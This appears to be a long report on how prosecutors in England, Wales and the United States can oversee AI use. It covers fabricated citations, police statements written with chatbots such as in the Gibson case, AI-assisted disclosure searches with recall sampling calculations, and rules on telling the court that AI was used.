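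A longer list, Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, covers the whole United Kingdom. It reached 100 entries in October, up from the two or three cases Lee knew of in February 2025. He includes suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones, and warns that an entry does not prove that anyone used AI. He provisionally classifies 64% of the entries as concerning people without a lawyer and 18% as concerning lawyers or their firms, while the rest are mixed or unclear. These shares cannot show which group makes mistakes at a higher rate, because nobody knows how many documents each group filed.

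Lee's breakdown by court has no entries from the magistrates' courts or the Crown Court, where nearly all English prosecutions take place. This is weak evidence that prosecutors there cite real cases, because many lower-court decisions are never published. Lee told the Guardian that the known cases may be the "tip of the iceberg".

American figures have the same weakness. CalMatters reported in August 2026 that the researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 130 false filings linked to AI in California alone. An earlier ABA Journal article, published before the Nevada County office conceded that its briefs appeared to be AI-generated, found only one case involving prosecutors in a Paris researcher's database, and that case was from Israel. Prosecutors may cite invented cases less often than other lawyers. But the California Public Defenders Association argues that prosecutors' mistakes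 are less likely to be discovered, and the English cases partly support this. The CPS disclosed the record citing *R v J* only after the boy's family had gone to the High Court. A defendant who pleads guilty without a lawyer is unlikely to ask for such a record or check the cases it cites.

A prosecution service could get a much better figure by randomly sampling documents from all its lawyers, the same method it could use to measure omissions in summaries. Someone who did not write the documents would look up every case cited and record whether it exists and supports the point. The CPS's review of 78 cases came close to this, but it sampled only the work of the one lawyer already known to have made the mistake.

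## What can a prosecutor check when the police used AI to prepare the file?

A prosecutor can check a doubtful citation in a legal database, but has no similar way to check what a witness told a police officer. Prosecutors know most of the evidence from statements, reports and summaries that the police wrote, and can compare these only with material that the police have sent or will send on request. If an officer used AI to write a document, its source may be a recording on a police server or a conversation that nobody recorded.

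### What reaches the prosecutor

The government guidance *Criminal casefiles* explains that the National File Standard in England and Wales lists the forms that belong in each type of file, depending on factors such as the offence and the defendant's plea. The file usually includes a police summary of the facts. The 2020 edition of the charging guidance, which is no longer in force, required this summary to describe any audio-visual evidence and its provenance, according to *Audio-visual evidence under the Director of Public Prosecution's Guidance on Charging 2020*, a guide by the law firm Olliers. A prosecutor who knows where a recording came from can ask for it. The equivalent for AI would be a note of which documents a model helped to write, and from what material.

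Such a note would help most when one document is based on another. Suppose that after the pub fight, an officer's body camera records a conversation with one of the injured man's friends. Software transcribes it, a language model turns the transcript into a statement, the friend signs it, and the model condenses it into two lines of the case summary. The friend said he heard the punch, but according to the statement he saw it. A prosecutor who compares the summary with the signed statement will find that they match. The prosecutor can discover the mistake only from the recording, and the friend's signature makes it less likely that anyone will ask for it.

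The transcript may contain AI errors too. In *Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI*, a June 2026 speech, Jones said the government is funding transcription and translation tools for the police. She described a case where software translated a large amount of downloaded data from Romanian, which led to the arrest of a gang. A prosecutor who doesn't read Romanian would need a human translator to check such a translation.

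Prosecutors also can't be expected to know how every police tool tends to fail. In *Police use of AI*, Cardoso (2026) reported for the campaign group Liberty that researchers have mapped more than 70 AI tools in police use across England and Wales.

Police supervisors are better placed than prosecutors to check AI text, because they can get at the recordings and speak to the officer. But a supervisor who confirms only that every form is present and complete has not checked the text against its sources. Some forces also have "gatekeepers", who screen files before the CPS receives them. The *Joint Case Building Inspection Report* (2025), by the CPS and police inspectorates (HMCPSI and HMICFRS), covers both roles.

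The November 2026 charging guidance is the obvious place for rules on declaring AI use. It applies to every investigator who asks the CPS for a charging decision, and its annexes set out the material that the police must supply. Supervisors are expected to support its consistent use. Decisions that breach it may face legal challenge and lead to civil liability, especially if the police have held the suspect in custody. The Director of Public Prosecutions can also revise it without writing a new edition, so a rule on AI could be updated as the tools change. The Director would publish a substantive but focused change as version 7.1.

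### Two investigations in Derbyshire

In June 2026, Derbyshire Police announced a criminal investigation into an allegation of perverting the course of justice. The force said it concerned an officer's alleged use of AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases". The force had removed the officer from frontline duties but had made no arrests, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026). The CPS confirmed it was in contact with defence teams and the courts about cases that might be affected.

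Irish Legal News' *England* attributes the more detailed allegations to unnamed sources, who claim that the officer, a detective, used a chatbot to write victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors. He allegedly told it to make the statements as powerful as possible and to produce material likely to support a charge. The outlet also reported that rape convictions were under review, but the CPS had not disclosed how many. The detective had not been charged by late August.

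If the allegation about the summaries is true, the detective's prompts undermined the evidential stage of the charging test. A prosecutor has to decide whether a conviction is more likely than not, and a summary written to make a conviction look likely will omit or play down the evidence against it. The prosecutor could still have read the statements behind the summary, but if the chatbot had also written some of them, they would have supported the summary. In rape cases the police often record the complainant's account on video, which gives the prosecutor a version that no chatbot has rewritten.

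The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against the police in England and Wales, is investigating a detective chief inspector at the same force. *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records*, an unsigned Daily News summary, describes this case as separate from that of the officer accused of generating evidence. The force referred the detective chief inspector to the IOPC on 23 June, after an internal review of the detective's AI use, and the IOPC began its inquiry in August.

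A senior UK detective allegedly used Microsoft Copilot to form policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations, according to TechSpot's October report, *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026), which drew on the BBC. The detective is also accused of entering sensitive case information into it. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) has served a gross misconduct notice, which tells an officer what the allegation is, but has made no finding.

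Senior investigators keep a record of their decisions partly so that others can test their reasons later, and defence lawyers may search it for flaws at trial. If Copilot supplied the reasons, a prosecutor reading a well-argued entry would have no way to tell whether the detective had those reasons when making the decision.

A list of approved tools would not have exposed this. Derbyshire had approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, as long as officers did not enter operational, sensitive or personal data. That condition is hard to meet in casework, because almost any useful summary of a criminal case requires such data. Staff can also evade bans on other tools. Daily News reports that Gloucestershire's police dismissed a staff member who had repeatedly got around security restrictions to use chatbots for police work.

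### A victim statement written to raise the sentence

The Court of Appeal has ruled on a case in which the officer's prompt is known. Jerome Gibson pleaded guilty to offences that included inflicting grievous bodily harm and threatening someone with a blade, and a judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison. At the sentencing hearing, the prosecution relied on a victim personal statement, which describes how a crime has affected the victim. Dolan and Hill (2026) explain in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* that a police officer had produced the statement by uploading the victim's interview transcript to Copilot.

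The officer asked Copilot for the most "impactful" statement possible and told it to make the statement meet the higher harm category in the sentencing guideline, which he quoted. He wrote that the goal was "the highest sentence and the most tear-jerking" statement. In September 2026 the court called this "deplorable" and said that no statement prepared in this way should ever be used in a criminal case. By then the officer was off frontline duties and under investigation over this and other cases. The case strongly resembles the first Derbyshire investigation, but Dolan and Hill do not name the officer's force.

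The appeal still failed on this point. The sentencing judge had recognised the statement as rhetoric and used only a few facts from it, chiefly that Gibson wore a balaclava and that the victim feared he would kill her. The Court of Appeal was satisfied that the victim had said these things in her interview.

This case shows a limit of source checks. A prosecutor who compared each fact in the statement with the transcript might have found nothing false, because the officer had mainly asked for a change of emphasis. The statement's style revealed the problem, and style is easy to change. If the officer had asked for the same emphasis in plain, hesitant language, the judge might not have noticed. The prompt is much better evidence of what went wrong, but a prosecutor will not normally see it.

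A signature would not have solved the problem either. Officers have long written statements for witnesses, and Dolan and Hill regard this as proper if the statement contains the witness's own uninfluenced account and the witness reads or hears it before adopting it as true. A prosecutor can confirm that a witness signed, but will find it much harder to know whether a frightened person who read a moving version of her own story noticed which parts the software had strengthened.

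Dolan and Hill suggest changing the statement of truth, the declaration at the end of a witness statement, so that witnesses either confirm that AI did not produce the statement or disclose that they used AI. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council recommended a similar declaration for civil cases, as Bot Mutiny reported. The council's version covers any AI tool that generated or influenced the substance of a statement. In criminal cases, the officer who typed the statement would also need to sign the declaration, since the witness may not know that the officer used AI.

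Witnesses may also use AI themselves before they speak to anyone, and a prosecutor who asks only whether the police used it would miss such cases. In *R v FGD*, a judge halted a rape trial after it emerged that the complainant had used AI to help her prepare for court. The Court of Appeal allowed the prosecution's appeal and said the case was "unlikely to be an isolated example". According to the Law Gazette, it called on police chiefs, the CPS and the committee that writes the criminal procedure rules to regulate the use of AI in criminal proceedings.

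### The police pause and the pilots

In June 2026 Alex Murray, the head of Police.AI, said he had told several forces to stop using AI to draft court statements and other material. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, citing the Financial Times, reported that some had started using commercial tools for this before anyone had fully assessed them. "We need to slow it down a bit," Murray said. He was not aware of any prosecution that had collapsed because of AI misuse.

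His main concern was reliability. West Midlands Police had recently been embarrassed by an error from Copilot, which they had used while preparing the case for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a football match in Birmingham. Copilot's output referred to disorder at an earlier match, but that match had never taken place. Anyone could have caught the error by looking up the fixture, but people outside the police may have no way to check a false sentence in a witness statement.

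The pause covers only some uses of generative AI, and reports differ on whether Murray told forces to stop or asked them to. Neither Police Professional nor Irish Legal News names the forces. A prosecutor who receives a file therefore can't assume that its statements contain no AI-generated text.

Police.AI, a centre launched on 10 June with at least £75 million over three years, is meanwhile preparing to spread AI much more widely. Its large pilots, in up to ten forces, cover tools that sort and summarise digital evidence and help prepare it for disclosure. The pilots run over 2026–27, and expansion to all forces is planned for 2027, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026). The tools Thorne describes in Police Professional, which prepare and check case files, are due to expand on the same timetable.

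Jones said that Police.AI would test the underlying models for accuracy and bias once, on behalf of every force, and that technical assessments would accompany the pilots. Prosecutors could benefit from this, and it is better than 43 forces each buying software and trusting that it works. But a general test of a model does not show how often a particular tool leaves out something that would help the accused. And if the same model prepares a file and then checks its quality, it may miss the same thing twice.

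The government also wants Police.AI to free at least six million hours of police time by the end of 2028, so forces will be under pressure to keep checks short. If officers save an hour on a file and prosecutors spend an extra half-hour checking it, the police can report the whole hour as a saving. The pilots should therefore also measure the time prosecutors spend on these files.

Jones promised a public registry of the AI tools that police forces use, which she hoped would be ready by the autumn. A prosecutor could use it to check which products a force has, but not whether an officer used one in a given case. It would presumably not list unapproved chatbots.

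### American rules on AI-written reports

In the United States, the debate has centred on police reports. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells Draft One, software that drafts a report from the camera's audio. The officer must check and approve the draft. In one AI-written report in Utah, an officer turned into a frog because the software had picked up a Disney film playing in the background. TechSpot says someone noticed before the report was submitted, but most errors are less obvious.

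In September 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told local police chiefs that it would not accept reports written with the help of AI. It had seen an otherwise good report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. The office said it hoped to rely on such reports one day.

Refusing AI-written reports is simple, and it keeps the officer's own account at the centre of the report. But the rule is hard to enforce because prosecutors can't reliably recognise AI text and must rely on officers to be honest about what they used. It also gives an officer who has already used AI a reason to hide it.

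Utah and California both passed laws on AI-written reports in 2025. Utah requires a disclaimer on any report written wholly or partly by generative AI, and the author must certify that they have checked the report for accuracy. The prosecutor learns that AI was involved but not what it contributed, so a report written entirely by AI could carry the same disclaimer as one in which AI rewrote a paragraph.

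California's law, Senate Bill 524, goes further. Each page of the report must state that AI wrote it fully or in part and name the program, and the officer must sign to verify that the facts are true. The police must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report. They must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video or audio the AI used.

The AI's first draft helps a prosecutor separate the machine's mistakes from the officer's. If the draft quotes the suspect as saying "I hit him" and the final report has "I hit him first", the officer added a word that could defeat a claim of self-defence. The recording would show whether the suspect said it. If the draft and the report are identical, the officer may have had nothing to correct, or may not have read the draft properly.

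California's list of records does not include the officer's prompt. This may matter little for a product that works from camera audio in a fixed way, but it matters a great deal for a general chatbot. In the Gibson case, a first draft would already have had the emphasis the officer wanted, so comparing it with the final statement might have revealed nothing.

| Measure | Was AI used? | First draft | Recording | Officer's own memory |
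|---|---|---|---|---|
| King County's refusal | Only if the officer admits it | No | No | Protected if officers comply |
| Utah's law | Yes, if labelled | No | No | Officer certifies accuracy |
| California's law | Yes, if labelled | Kept by the police | Identified in the audit trail | Officer verifies the facts |
| Police pause in England and Wales | No | No | No | Protected for some statements if forces comply |
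| Police.AI's planned registry | Only that the force has the tool | No | No | No |

*What each measure lets a prosecutor verify*

None of these measures lets a prosecutor test the officer's memory directly. Body-camera audio captures what people said, but not that the suspect's hands were shaking or that the injured man was holding a bottle. If the software writes the first draft, the officer may correct its errors without adding what it left out. Months later, the officer may reread the report before giving evidence and remember the software's version. Officers could reduce this risk by dictating and saving a few sentences of their own before opening the draft. A prosecutor could then compare the two accounts.

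### What to ask the police

Thorne lists questions that a defence lawyer might put to the police, and a prosecutor could ask most of them before charging. They cover what information the AI received, what it produced, whether anyone checked every claim against the original evidence, what changed afterwards, and whether a complete record exists. A chatbot's own explanation cannot replace that record, because the explanation may not match how the chatbot produced the text.

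These questions take time, so prosecutors need to choose which parts of the file to question. In the pub fight case, there is little point in asking who drafted the paragraph about the ambulance. The self-defence claim depends on who threw the first punch, so the prosecutor should ask for the recording behind any statement about that. If no recording exists and AI wrote the statement, another officer could take a fresh account from the witness without showing them the first statement.

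A prosecutor who asks whether AI was used in a particular case will not catch an officer who lies about it. Police forces are better placed to find such misuse because they can review what their staff typed into approved tools. The second Derbyshire case began with an internal review. The CPS could ask forces to carry out these reviews regularly and report any misuse that affected a file. It would then learn of a problem with one officer's statements in time to reconsider that officer's other cases, including those in which the defendant has already pleaded guilty.

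## How can prosecutors oversee an AI search of evidence they cannot read in full?

A prosecutor could read the several thousand phone messages in the pub fight case in a few days, but nobody could read everything in a large fraud case. The average fraud case has more than four million documents, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. At 30 seconds a document, one lawyer would need about 20 years to read them all. Prosecutors therefore use software to select what people will read, and to oversee that software, they have to find out what it missed.

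### The duty to disclose

In England and Wales, the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 governs the duty to disclose material that may help the defence. The duty extends to "unused" material, which the prosecution does not rely on at trial. Parliament passed the act after repeated failures to disclose contributed to miscarriages of justice, according to the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026).

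Investigators must follow reasonable lines of inquiry, whether they point towards or away from the suspect, and keep any material that may be relevant. A disclosure officer examines this material, lists the unused items on schedules, and alerts the prosecutor to any that may meet the legal test for disclosure. The prosecutor applies that test and must keep reviewing the decision as the case develops. The defence receives the items that meet the test and usually the schedule of non-sensitive material.

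In the United States, the equivalent duty comes from *Brady v. Maryland*, a Supreme Court case in which prosecutors had hidden another man's confession to a murder. Prosecutors must disclose significant evidence that favours the accused or discredits a prosecution witness. But *AI Suppression* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2026) points out that courts have not settled what happens when such evidence sits unread on a government hard drive and nobody on the prosecution side knows about it. If prosecutors are liable only for what somebody on their side knew, a narrow search protects them. The paper argues that courts should hold them liable for all such evidence they control, which would give them a reason to search well.

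American prosecutors often turn over the entire case file, according to *Big Data and Brady Disclosures*. The defence then doesn't depend on the prosecution's search, but its lawyers have to search the same unread terabytes with a smaller staff. The British government has rejected a more limited version, in which prosecutors could return a defendant's own data without listing its contents. The Home Office objected that this would typically require investigators to extract everything on a device, whereas they are legally required to take only what they need.

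### How an AI-assisted review works

A review of a large collection usually has five steps:

1. Investigators copy the phones, computers and servers. Software extracts the text, opens attachments and zipped folders, and removes duplicates.
2. A tool searches or ranks the documents. The simplest method is a list of keywords. In technology-assisted review, lawyers mark a batch of documents as relevant or irrelevant, a model ranks the rest by how likely they are to be relevant, and the lawyers mark the highest-ranked batch. They repeat this until several batches in a row contain nothing relevant. Some newer products use language models.
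3. People read what the tool returns and decide what the prosecution must disclose.
4. Somebody reads a random sample of the documents that the tool discarded, to estimate how much it missed.
5. The disclosure officer completes the schedules, and the prosecution sends the defence its schedule and the documents that meet the test.

An office can skip the sampling and still produce a schedule that looks complete.

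According to an article in the American Bar Association's criminal justice magazine (ABA, 2026), technology-assisted review has long been faster and more accurate than human reviewers in civil cases. But critics cited by Hartline and colleagues say the tools lack rigorous benchmarks. The civil results also may not carry over to criminal disclosure, where prosecutors need to find anything that could help the accused, whatever its subject.

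### What a sample can show

In a hypothetical case, the prosecution must disclose 2,000 of 1,000,000 documents. The tool returns 50,000 documents, including 1,700 of those 2,000.

| | Must be disclosed | Need not be disclosed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned by the tool | 1,700 | 48,300 | 50,000 |
| Discarded by the tool | 300 | 949,700 | 950,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of the disclosable documents that the tool found:

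recall = 1,700 ÷ 2,000 = 85%

Precision is the share of the returned documents that are disclosable:

precision = 1,700 ÷ 50,000 = 3.4%

Low precision wastes reviewers' time, because they will read 48,300 irrelevant documents. Even so, reading the whole returned set at 30 seconds per document takes about 420 hours, compared with 8,300 hours for the full collection. Low recall is worse for the accused, because nobody reads the 300 relevant documents that the tool missed.

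Reviewers cannot detect low recall by reading the returned documents, however carefully. If the tool had missed 3,000 disclosable documents instead of 300, its recall would be only 36%, but the reviewers would still have the same 50,000 documents to read and would find the same 1,700. American prosecutors and defence lawyers surveyed by the law professor Jenia Turner reported using AI cautiously, for tasks where they saw little risk or could reduce it through human review, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Turner on AI Discovery in Criminal Cases* (2026). Human review of search results reduces only part of the risk, because it removes documents that the tool wrongly returned but does not recover those it wrongly discarded. Turner warns that a prosecutor who relies uncritically on AI to find favourable evidence can violate the defendant's right to due process if the AI misses it.

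The office therefore has to look in the discarded pile. Suppose it reads a random sample of 3,000 documents from the 950,000. About one in 3,200 is disclosable, so the chance of finding none is:

(1 − 300 ÷ 950,000)^3,000 ≈ 39%

The tool could have missed more than a third of what the defence should have received even if the office finds no misses in a random sample of 3,000 discarded documents. The office could easily take such a result to mean that the search had worked. When a random sample of *n* documents contains no misses, the 95% upper limit on the rate of misses is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. Here that is 0.1%, or about 950 of the 950,000 discarded documents. If the tool had missed that many, its recall would be only 64%.

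To bring the upper limit down to 300 missed documents, the office would need to read a sample of about 9,500 and find none that should be disclosed, which would take roughly 80 hours. An office could spend that long on a major fraud case but not on an ordinary assault. If the sample does contain a disclosable document, the office should search again for others like it. Finding one in a sample of 3,000 suggests that the tool missed about 320 documents, but the true number could plausibly be from fewer than ten to nearly 1,800.

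These calculations also assume that the person reading the sample recognises a disclosable document. A reader who does not know that the suspect claims self-defence could mark the message about "sorting out" the suspect as irrelevant. Recall also gives every document the same weight, so it does not show whether the 300 missed documents are near-copies of emails the defence already has or include the only one that clears the accused.

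### Searching separately for evidence of innocence

A search tool may be much better at finding evidence of guilt than evidence of innocence. Emails about a bribe often involve the same few people, dates and code words, so finding one email helps a model find the others. Evidence that helps the defence may have little in common. An alibi, a witness's grudge and a sign that somebody else committed the crime could appear in three unrelated conversations.

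Hartline and colleagues simulated technology-assisted review with various settings on invented documents, represented as points on a plane with similar documents close together. When the simulated reviewers marked only incriminating documents as relevant, the tool missed the favourable ones. When they marked both kinds but the favourable documents were rare, a single search still found none, because the first random batch contained no favourable example for the model to learn from. A separate search for favourable documents found them soon after the first one turned up.

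The same difficulty would arise in the example with 2,000 disclosable documents in a million, because a random first batch of 100 would contain none of them about 82% of the time. Reviewers can instead start with keywords drawn from what the accused has said.

Hartline and colleagues recommend that prosecutors run the tool twice, once for incriminating evidence and once for evidence favourable to the defence. Separate searches keep reviewers from stopping when the incriminating documents run out. The simulations used no real case files or commercial products, and they did not measure how often favourable evidence goes missing in practice. More flexible models also did well with a single search on some of the harder data. But a second search is a small burden compared with the harm of a wrongful conviction, and an office can start using one without waiting for better research.

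It does require prosecutors to think like the defence, which even honest ones can fail to do. Hartline and colleagues cite a study of 386 American rulings on disclosure, in which 42% of the violations were unintentional.

### Files that never reached the search

Two failures at the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes complex fraud and bribery, show which errors checking a sample can and cannot detect. AI caused neither failure, but both could affect an AI tool because it can only rank the text it receives.

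The first fault concerned punctuation. The SFO had set up its old software, Autonomy, in a way that made a search for "bribe" miss a document containing "I have paid a bribe." because of the full stop. Christopher Houssemayne du Boulay, a defence lawyer in the case that exposed the problem, wrote in the Law Gazette that some of the SFO's own search staff seemed to have known about it. In 2022 the SFO told him that it had missed a document supporting his client, a former executive at the security company G4S, "because of the punctuation". About six months later the SFO offered no evidence and the prosecution ended. A random sample of the discarded documents might well have exposed this fault, because the missed documents were in the system.

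Sampling documents from the system could not have exposed the other failure. In late 2025 the SFO discovered that Autonomy had failed to process more than 40 container files, such as zipped folders, which held about 600,000 items. These items were never searchable, so they were not in the discarded pile either. The SFO could not be ready for the trial of three men accused of bribery at the company London Mining, and it dropped the case in February 2026. An office can catch this kind of failure by comparing the files it collected with the files its software opened and accounting for any difference.

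The SFO has since replaced Autonomy. In February 2025, the SFO's interim legal director, Wagstaff, acknowledged in *Initial findings of our e-discovery review* that the search rules could have caused staff to miss disclosable material. The SFO then identified 66 past cases with convictions to check. A year later, Luxton reported in *Update on the Serious Fraud Office's e-discovery review* that only three remained to be checked and that nothing found so far cast doubt on a conviction.

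How reassuring this is depends on whether the SFO repeated the faulty searches. Houssemayne du Boulay told the Law Gazette that the SFO had resisted repeating them in the reviews he knew about, while the SFO said it had corrected the search terms wherever it needed to repeat a search. Reading the documents that the original search returned would not reveal the ones it missed because of the punctuation rule. A separate review of the container files covers about 20 cases.

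### Human control in Salt Lake County

Video creates a smaller version of the same problem. Sim Gill, the district attorney of Salt Lake County in Utah, described a 45-minute call attended by five officers with body cameras, which produces nearly four hours of footage. KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence* reports that his office uses AI to produce searchable transcripts and direct prosecutors to moments that may matter, which they then watch themselves. Gill said in October 2026 that the office "is not surrendering its judgment to technology". The office does not use AI to write court motions or make substantive legal decisions.

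This is a credible account of who makes the decisions and who checks the moments the software selects, but it is less convincing about the remaining footage. Gill said the technology eliminates "repetitive, unnecessary work", but a prosecutor can't be sure that footage was unnecessary without watching it. A transcript will not show that a suspect had his hands up, and it may miss a remark spoken while a siren was sounding.

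Salt Lake County could test its tool far more easily than a fraud office could. Someone could watch all the footage from 50 closed cases of the size Gill described, which would take about 190 hours, and list every moment that mattered. The county could then count how many of them the software had pointed to. This would measure recall directly instead of estimating it from a sample of discarded material.

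### The British reforms

In July 2026 the British government, then led by Keir Starmer, accepted 35 of the 45 recommendations in the barrister Jonathan Fisher's independent review of disclosure, according to Police Professional's *Home Office backs AI-assisted disclosure reforms to reduce police bureaucracy* (2026). Starmer's government left office later that year, so its successor must decide whether to carry out the reforms.

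The most important change is to the code of practice under the 1996 act. The Home Office agreed to make clear that technology may help to identify relevant material, flag items that may meet the disclosure test, and review large volumes of those items, and that nobody is expected to read everything. This partly formalises existing practice, since the SFO already uses technology-assisted review. Investigators, disclosure officers and prosecutors keep their legal duties, and the Home Office described technology as an aid to professional judgment, "not a substitute" for it.

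The government attached several conditions. A protocol for the police, prosecutors and other agencies will cover human oversight, testing and records that allow an audit. A national forum will agree on how to measure accuracy and will review the tools regularly. One of its two groups will include judges and defence representatives, although the Home Office's announcement did not list the defence among the members. The response sets no minimum recall or sample size, so the strength of these checks will depend largely on what the forum decides.

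AI will also help to write the schedules, at first only in pilots. The government wants to validate the tools in working conditions before wider use. Prosecutors use the descriptions in a schedule to choose which items to inspect, and the defence may have little other information about the items. If the AI describes a threatening message as "social conversation", readers of the schedule could miss the threat even if the search found the message. Checking a description means comparing it with the original, as with any other AI summary. The government also accepted schedules made from metadata, such as a file's date and sender. These are less likely to misdescribe an item's contents because they include little about them.

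Fisher also proposed that an officer certify, in each Crown Court case, the steps taken to ensure that staff configured the technology correctly and used it competently. The police and other agencies objected to personal certification, and the government preferred organisation-wide assurance. *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm* (2026), a critique by the law firm Peters & Peters, objects that this leaves the defence without a document in which a named officer vouches for the tool.

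An officer who signs a certificate without understanding the software would provide only nominal oversight and would be there mainly to take the blame. But a general approval of the software would not show that the search worked in a particular case. In the G4S case, the damage came from an unusual setting that the people writing the search terms did not know about or fully understand. It would be more useful for the person who tested the search to sign a record of the results, including how many discarded documents they read and what they found.

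### What the defence could check

The defence can improve a search because the accused often knows what to look for. A man accused of fraud may remember that the colleague who approved a payment had a nickname, which no investigator would think to search for. Brian Leveson, a retired judge who reviewed the criminal courts, recommended letting the defence propose search terms for unused material and, if a judge approves them, receive the results.

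The Home Office accepted this in principle but has not decided the timing, the judge's role or how it would work with AI tools. Agencies broadly supported the idea but warned of extra cost and delay, and said that defence requests would have to be necessary, proportionate and overseen by a judge. Counting the results first could settle many of these disputes. If a term returns 200 documents, reading them takes less than two hours, but a term that returns 200,000 needs narrowing.

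The defence needs to know more than the search terms. In the G4S case, the SFO invited the defence to propose its own terms, but these ran into the same punctuation problem because nobody had told the defence about it. The defence also needs to know the search settings, which files the software failed to open, what examples or instructions the model received, and how the search performed in tests. With the sample size and result, a defence lawyer can work out how many documents the search might have missed.

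In civil cases, one side sometimes lets the other read a small sample of the documents its search discarded. Hartline and colleagues explain why this is harder in criminal cases, where the sample may include witness statements that American prosecutors can lawfully withhold until later. It may also include strangers' medical records or intimate photographs. Computer scientists have designed procedures that let opponents check a search while seeing fewer irrelevant documents. A neutral expert could also read the sample and report only the result.

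Prosecutors have their own reasons for keeping their search methods secret. When the Serious Fraud Office refused an information request, it argued that details of how it searches could help criminals avoid detection. That is a reasonable objection to publishing the methods, but a weaker one to giving them to the defence in a particular case, because the accused can no longer change the data that investigators have seized, and a judge can restrict what the lawyers pass on.

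Under Fisher's proposed "intensive disclosure regime" for the largest cases, the prosecution would tell the court how it had configured and used its technology, and the defence would have to state whether it agreed with the search methods. A judge would then hold a hearing to resolve disputes, including what information about the software the defence should get, and possibly what access to it. So far the government has committed only to exploring a pilot.

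Many defence teams could not make use of full access even if they had it. Peters & Peters points out that lawyers may need to understand how a model was trained or prompted, and that firms doing publicly funded work may lack the money and expertise. It suggests that a single expert, appointed jointly by both sides, could explain to the court how the prosecution had used its tools and whether that use was appropriate. The firm concedes that such experts would be expensive and might not cope with cases of four million documents. But an expert could check a properly drawn sample instead of reading every document, and for many defendants that would be a better test of the search than they could afford themselves.

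## Must the accused and the court be told that AI was used?

A defence lawyer can ask how well an AI search worked only if they know that the prosecution ran one. Many prosecutors have no duty to tell them. British data protection law, for example, requires an authority to tell people about significant decisions taken without meaningful human involvement, but that rule does not cover a prosecutor who reads an AI summary and then decides. Whether anyone tells the accused, the defence or the court about AI use therefore depends mostly on criminal procedure and the rules of individual courts.

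### Four European answers

Latvia has the broadest disclosure duty in the CCPE's study. When Latvian prosecutors use AI, they must inform the court and the defence, in line with the law on criminal procedure. The CCPE mentions no exception for minor tasks, but it doesn't describe what the notice must contain.

In Germany, the case file must specify any use of AI in an investigation. German prosecutors reported using no AI themselves, so the rule mainly affects the police. Both the defence and the prosecutor can see this record, and the prosecutor can use it to decide which police documents to question.

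Luxembourg's prosecutors do not tell the court or defence lawyers when they use Copilot. Slovak prosecutors give no notice either. They may use AI for legal research, translation and general background, including in the social sciences, and according to the Slovak response, these uses do not affect decisions.

That explanation works fairly well for legal research, because the court and the defence can read the same statutes and judgments, but badly for translation. If a model translates a suspect's threat as a joke, a defence lawyer who doesn't read the original language has no reason to suspect a mistake. Latvian law generally requires machine translation of documents in criminal proceedings but exempts documents that contain witness testimony. Luxembourg also gives no notice of AI document analysis, which can hide a message that matters to the defence.

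### Court rules in England and Wales

Guidance for judges in England and Wales, issued in October 2025, says that lawyers who use AI responsibly usually have no reason to mention it. Judges may still ask them to confirm that they have verified their research. The guidance refers to all legal representatives and does not single out prosecutors.

The most detailed proposals come from the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts. Under its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), lawyers would not have to declare AI use in a written argument, as long as the document named the lawyer responsible for it. But for trial witness statements, they would have to declare that AI had not generated the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" what the witness said.

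The final report in October kept this distinction. Experts would have to disclose any use of AI that shaped the substance of their reports, in enough detail for the other side to test the evidence. The council rejected a general duty for lawyers to declare AI use or name their tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The interim report had raised the concern that naming a tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software.

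None of this binds prosecutors in criminal cases, which have their own rules and rule committee. The Director of Public Prosecutions sits on that committee with judges and other lawyers. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that it backed changes to expert witnesses' declarations, but do not record whether the changes concerned AI. The committee adopted no rule on advocates' use of AI at that meeting.

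Copying the civil proposals into criminal procedure would help with AI-written witness statements like the one in Gibson's case. But the proposals cover documents prepared for a court, and a prosecutor makes the charging decision before the case reaches court. An AI summary that led the prosecutor to charge might never appear in a court document.

The council also saw no pressing need for a statement about AI in civil disclosure lists, because the parties seemed to be cooperating and it knew of no disputes that had needed a judge. A lack of disputes is less reassuring in a criminal case, where the defence may simply not know that AI was used.

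### Court rules in the United States

American rules vary from court to court. In the Northern District of Texas, a federal court, the local civil rules require parties to disclose on the first page of a brief that they prepared it with generative AI. The judge can then ask which parts. An order by José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, goes further by requiring lawyers to identify the AI-generated passages, the tool and how they used it, and to certify that they have verified every citation. The order relies on a rule of civil procedure, so it is unclear how far it would apply in criminal cases.

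Other rules clearly apply to prosecutors, such as the disclosure policy that Kenosha County's district attorney broke. In February 2026, Oklahoma's highest criminal court adopted procedures that allow sanctions for misusing AI, according to Law360's *Oklahoma Criminal Court Adopts New Rules Governing AI Use* (2026). The same month, Canada's Ontario Superior Court of Justice announced separate directions for criminal proceedings in its *New Practice Directions on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

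### Arguments for and against notice

Notice gives the defence a reason to check how a document was produced. In the pub fight case, a defence lawyer or judge who knows that AI summarised the phone messages can ask whether anyone searched them for threats by the injured man. Judges who see the same tool in many cases may notice a recurring fault that no single defence lawyer could detect. New Law Journal reported that Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, has called for "new rules on transparency" in the courts alongside training and good governance.

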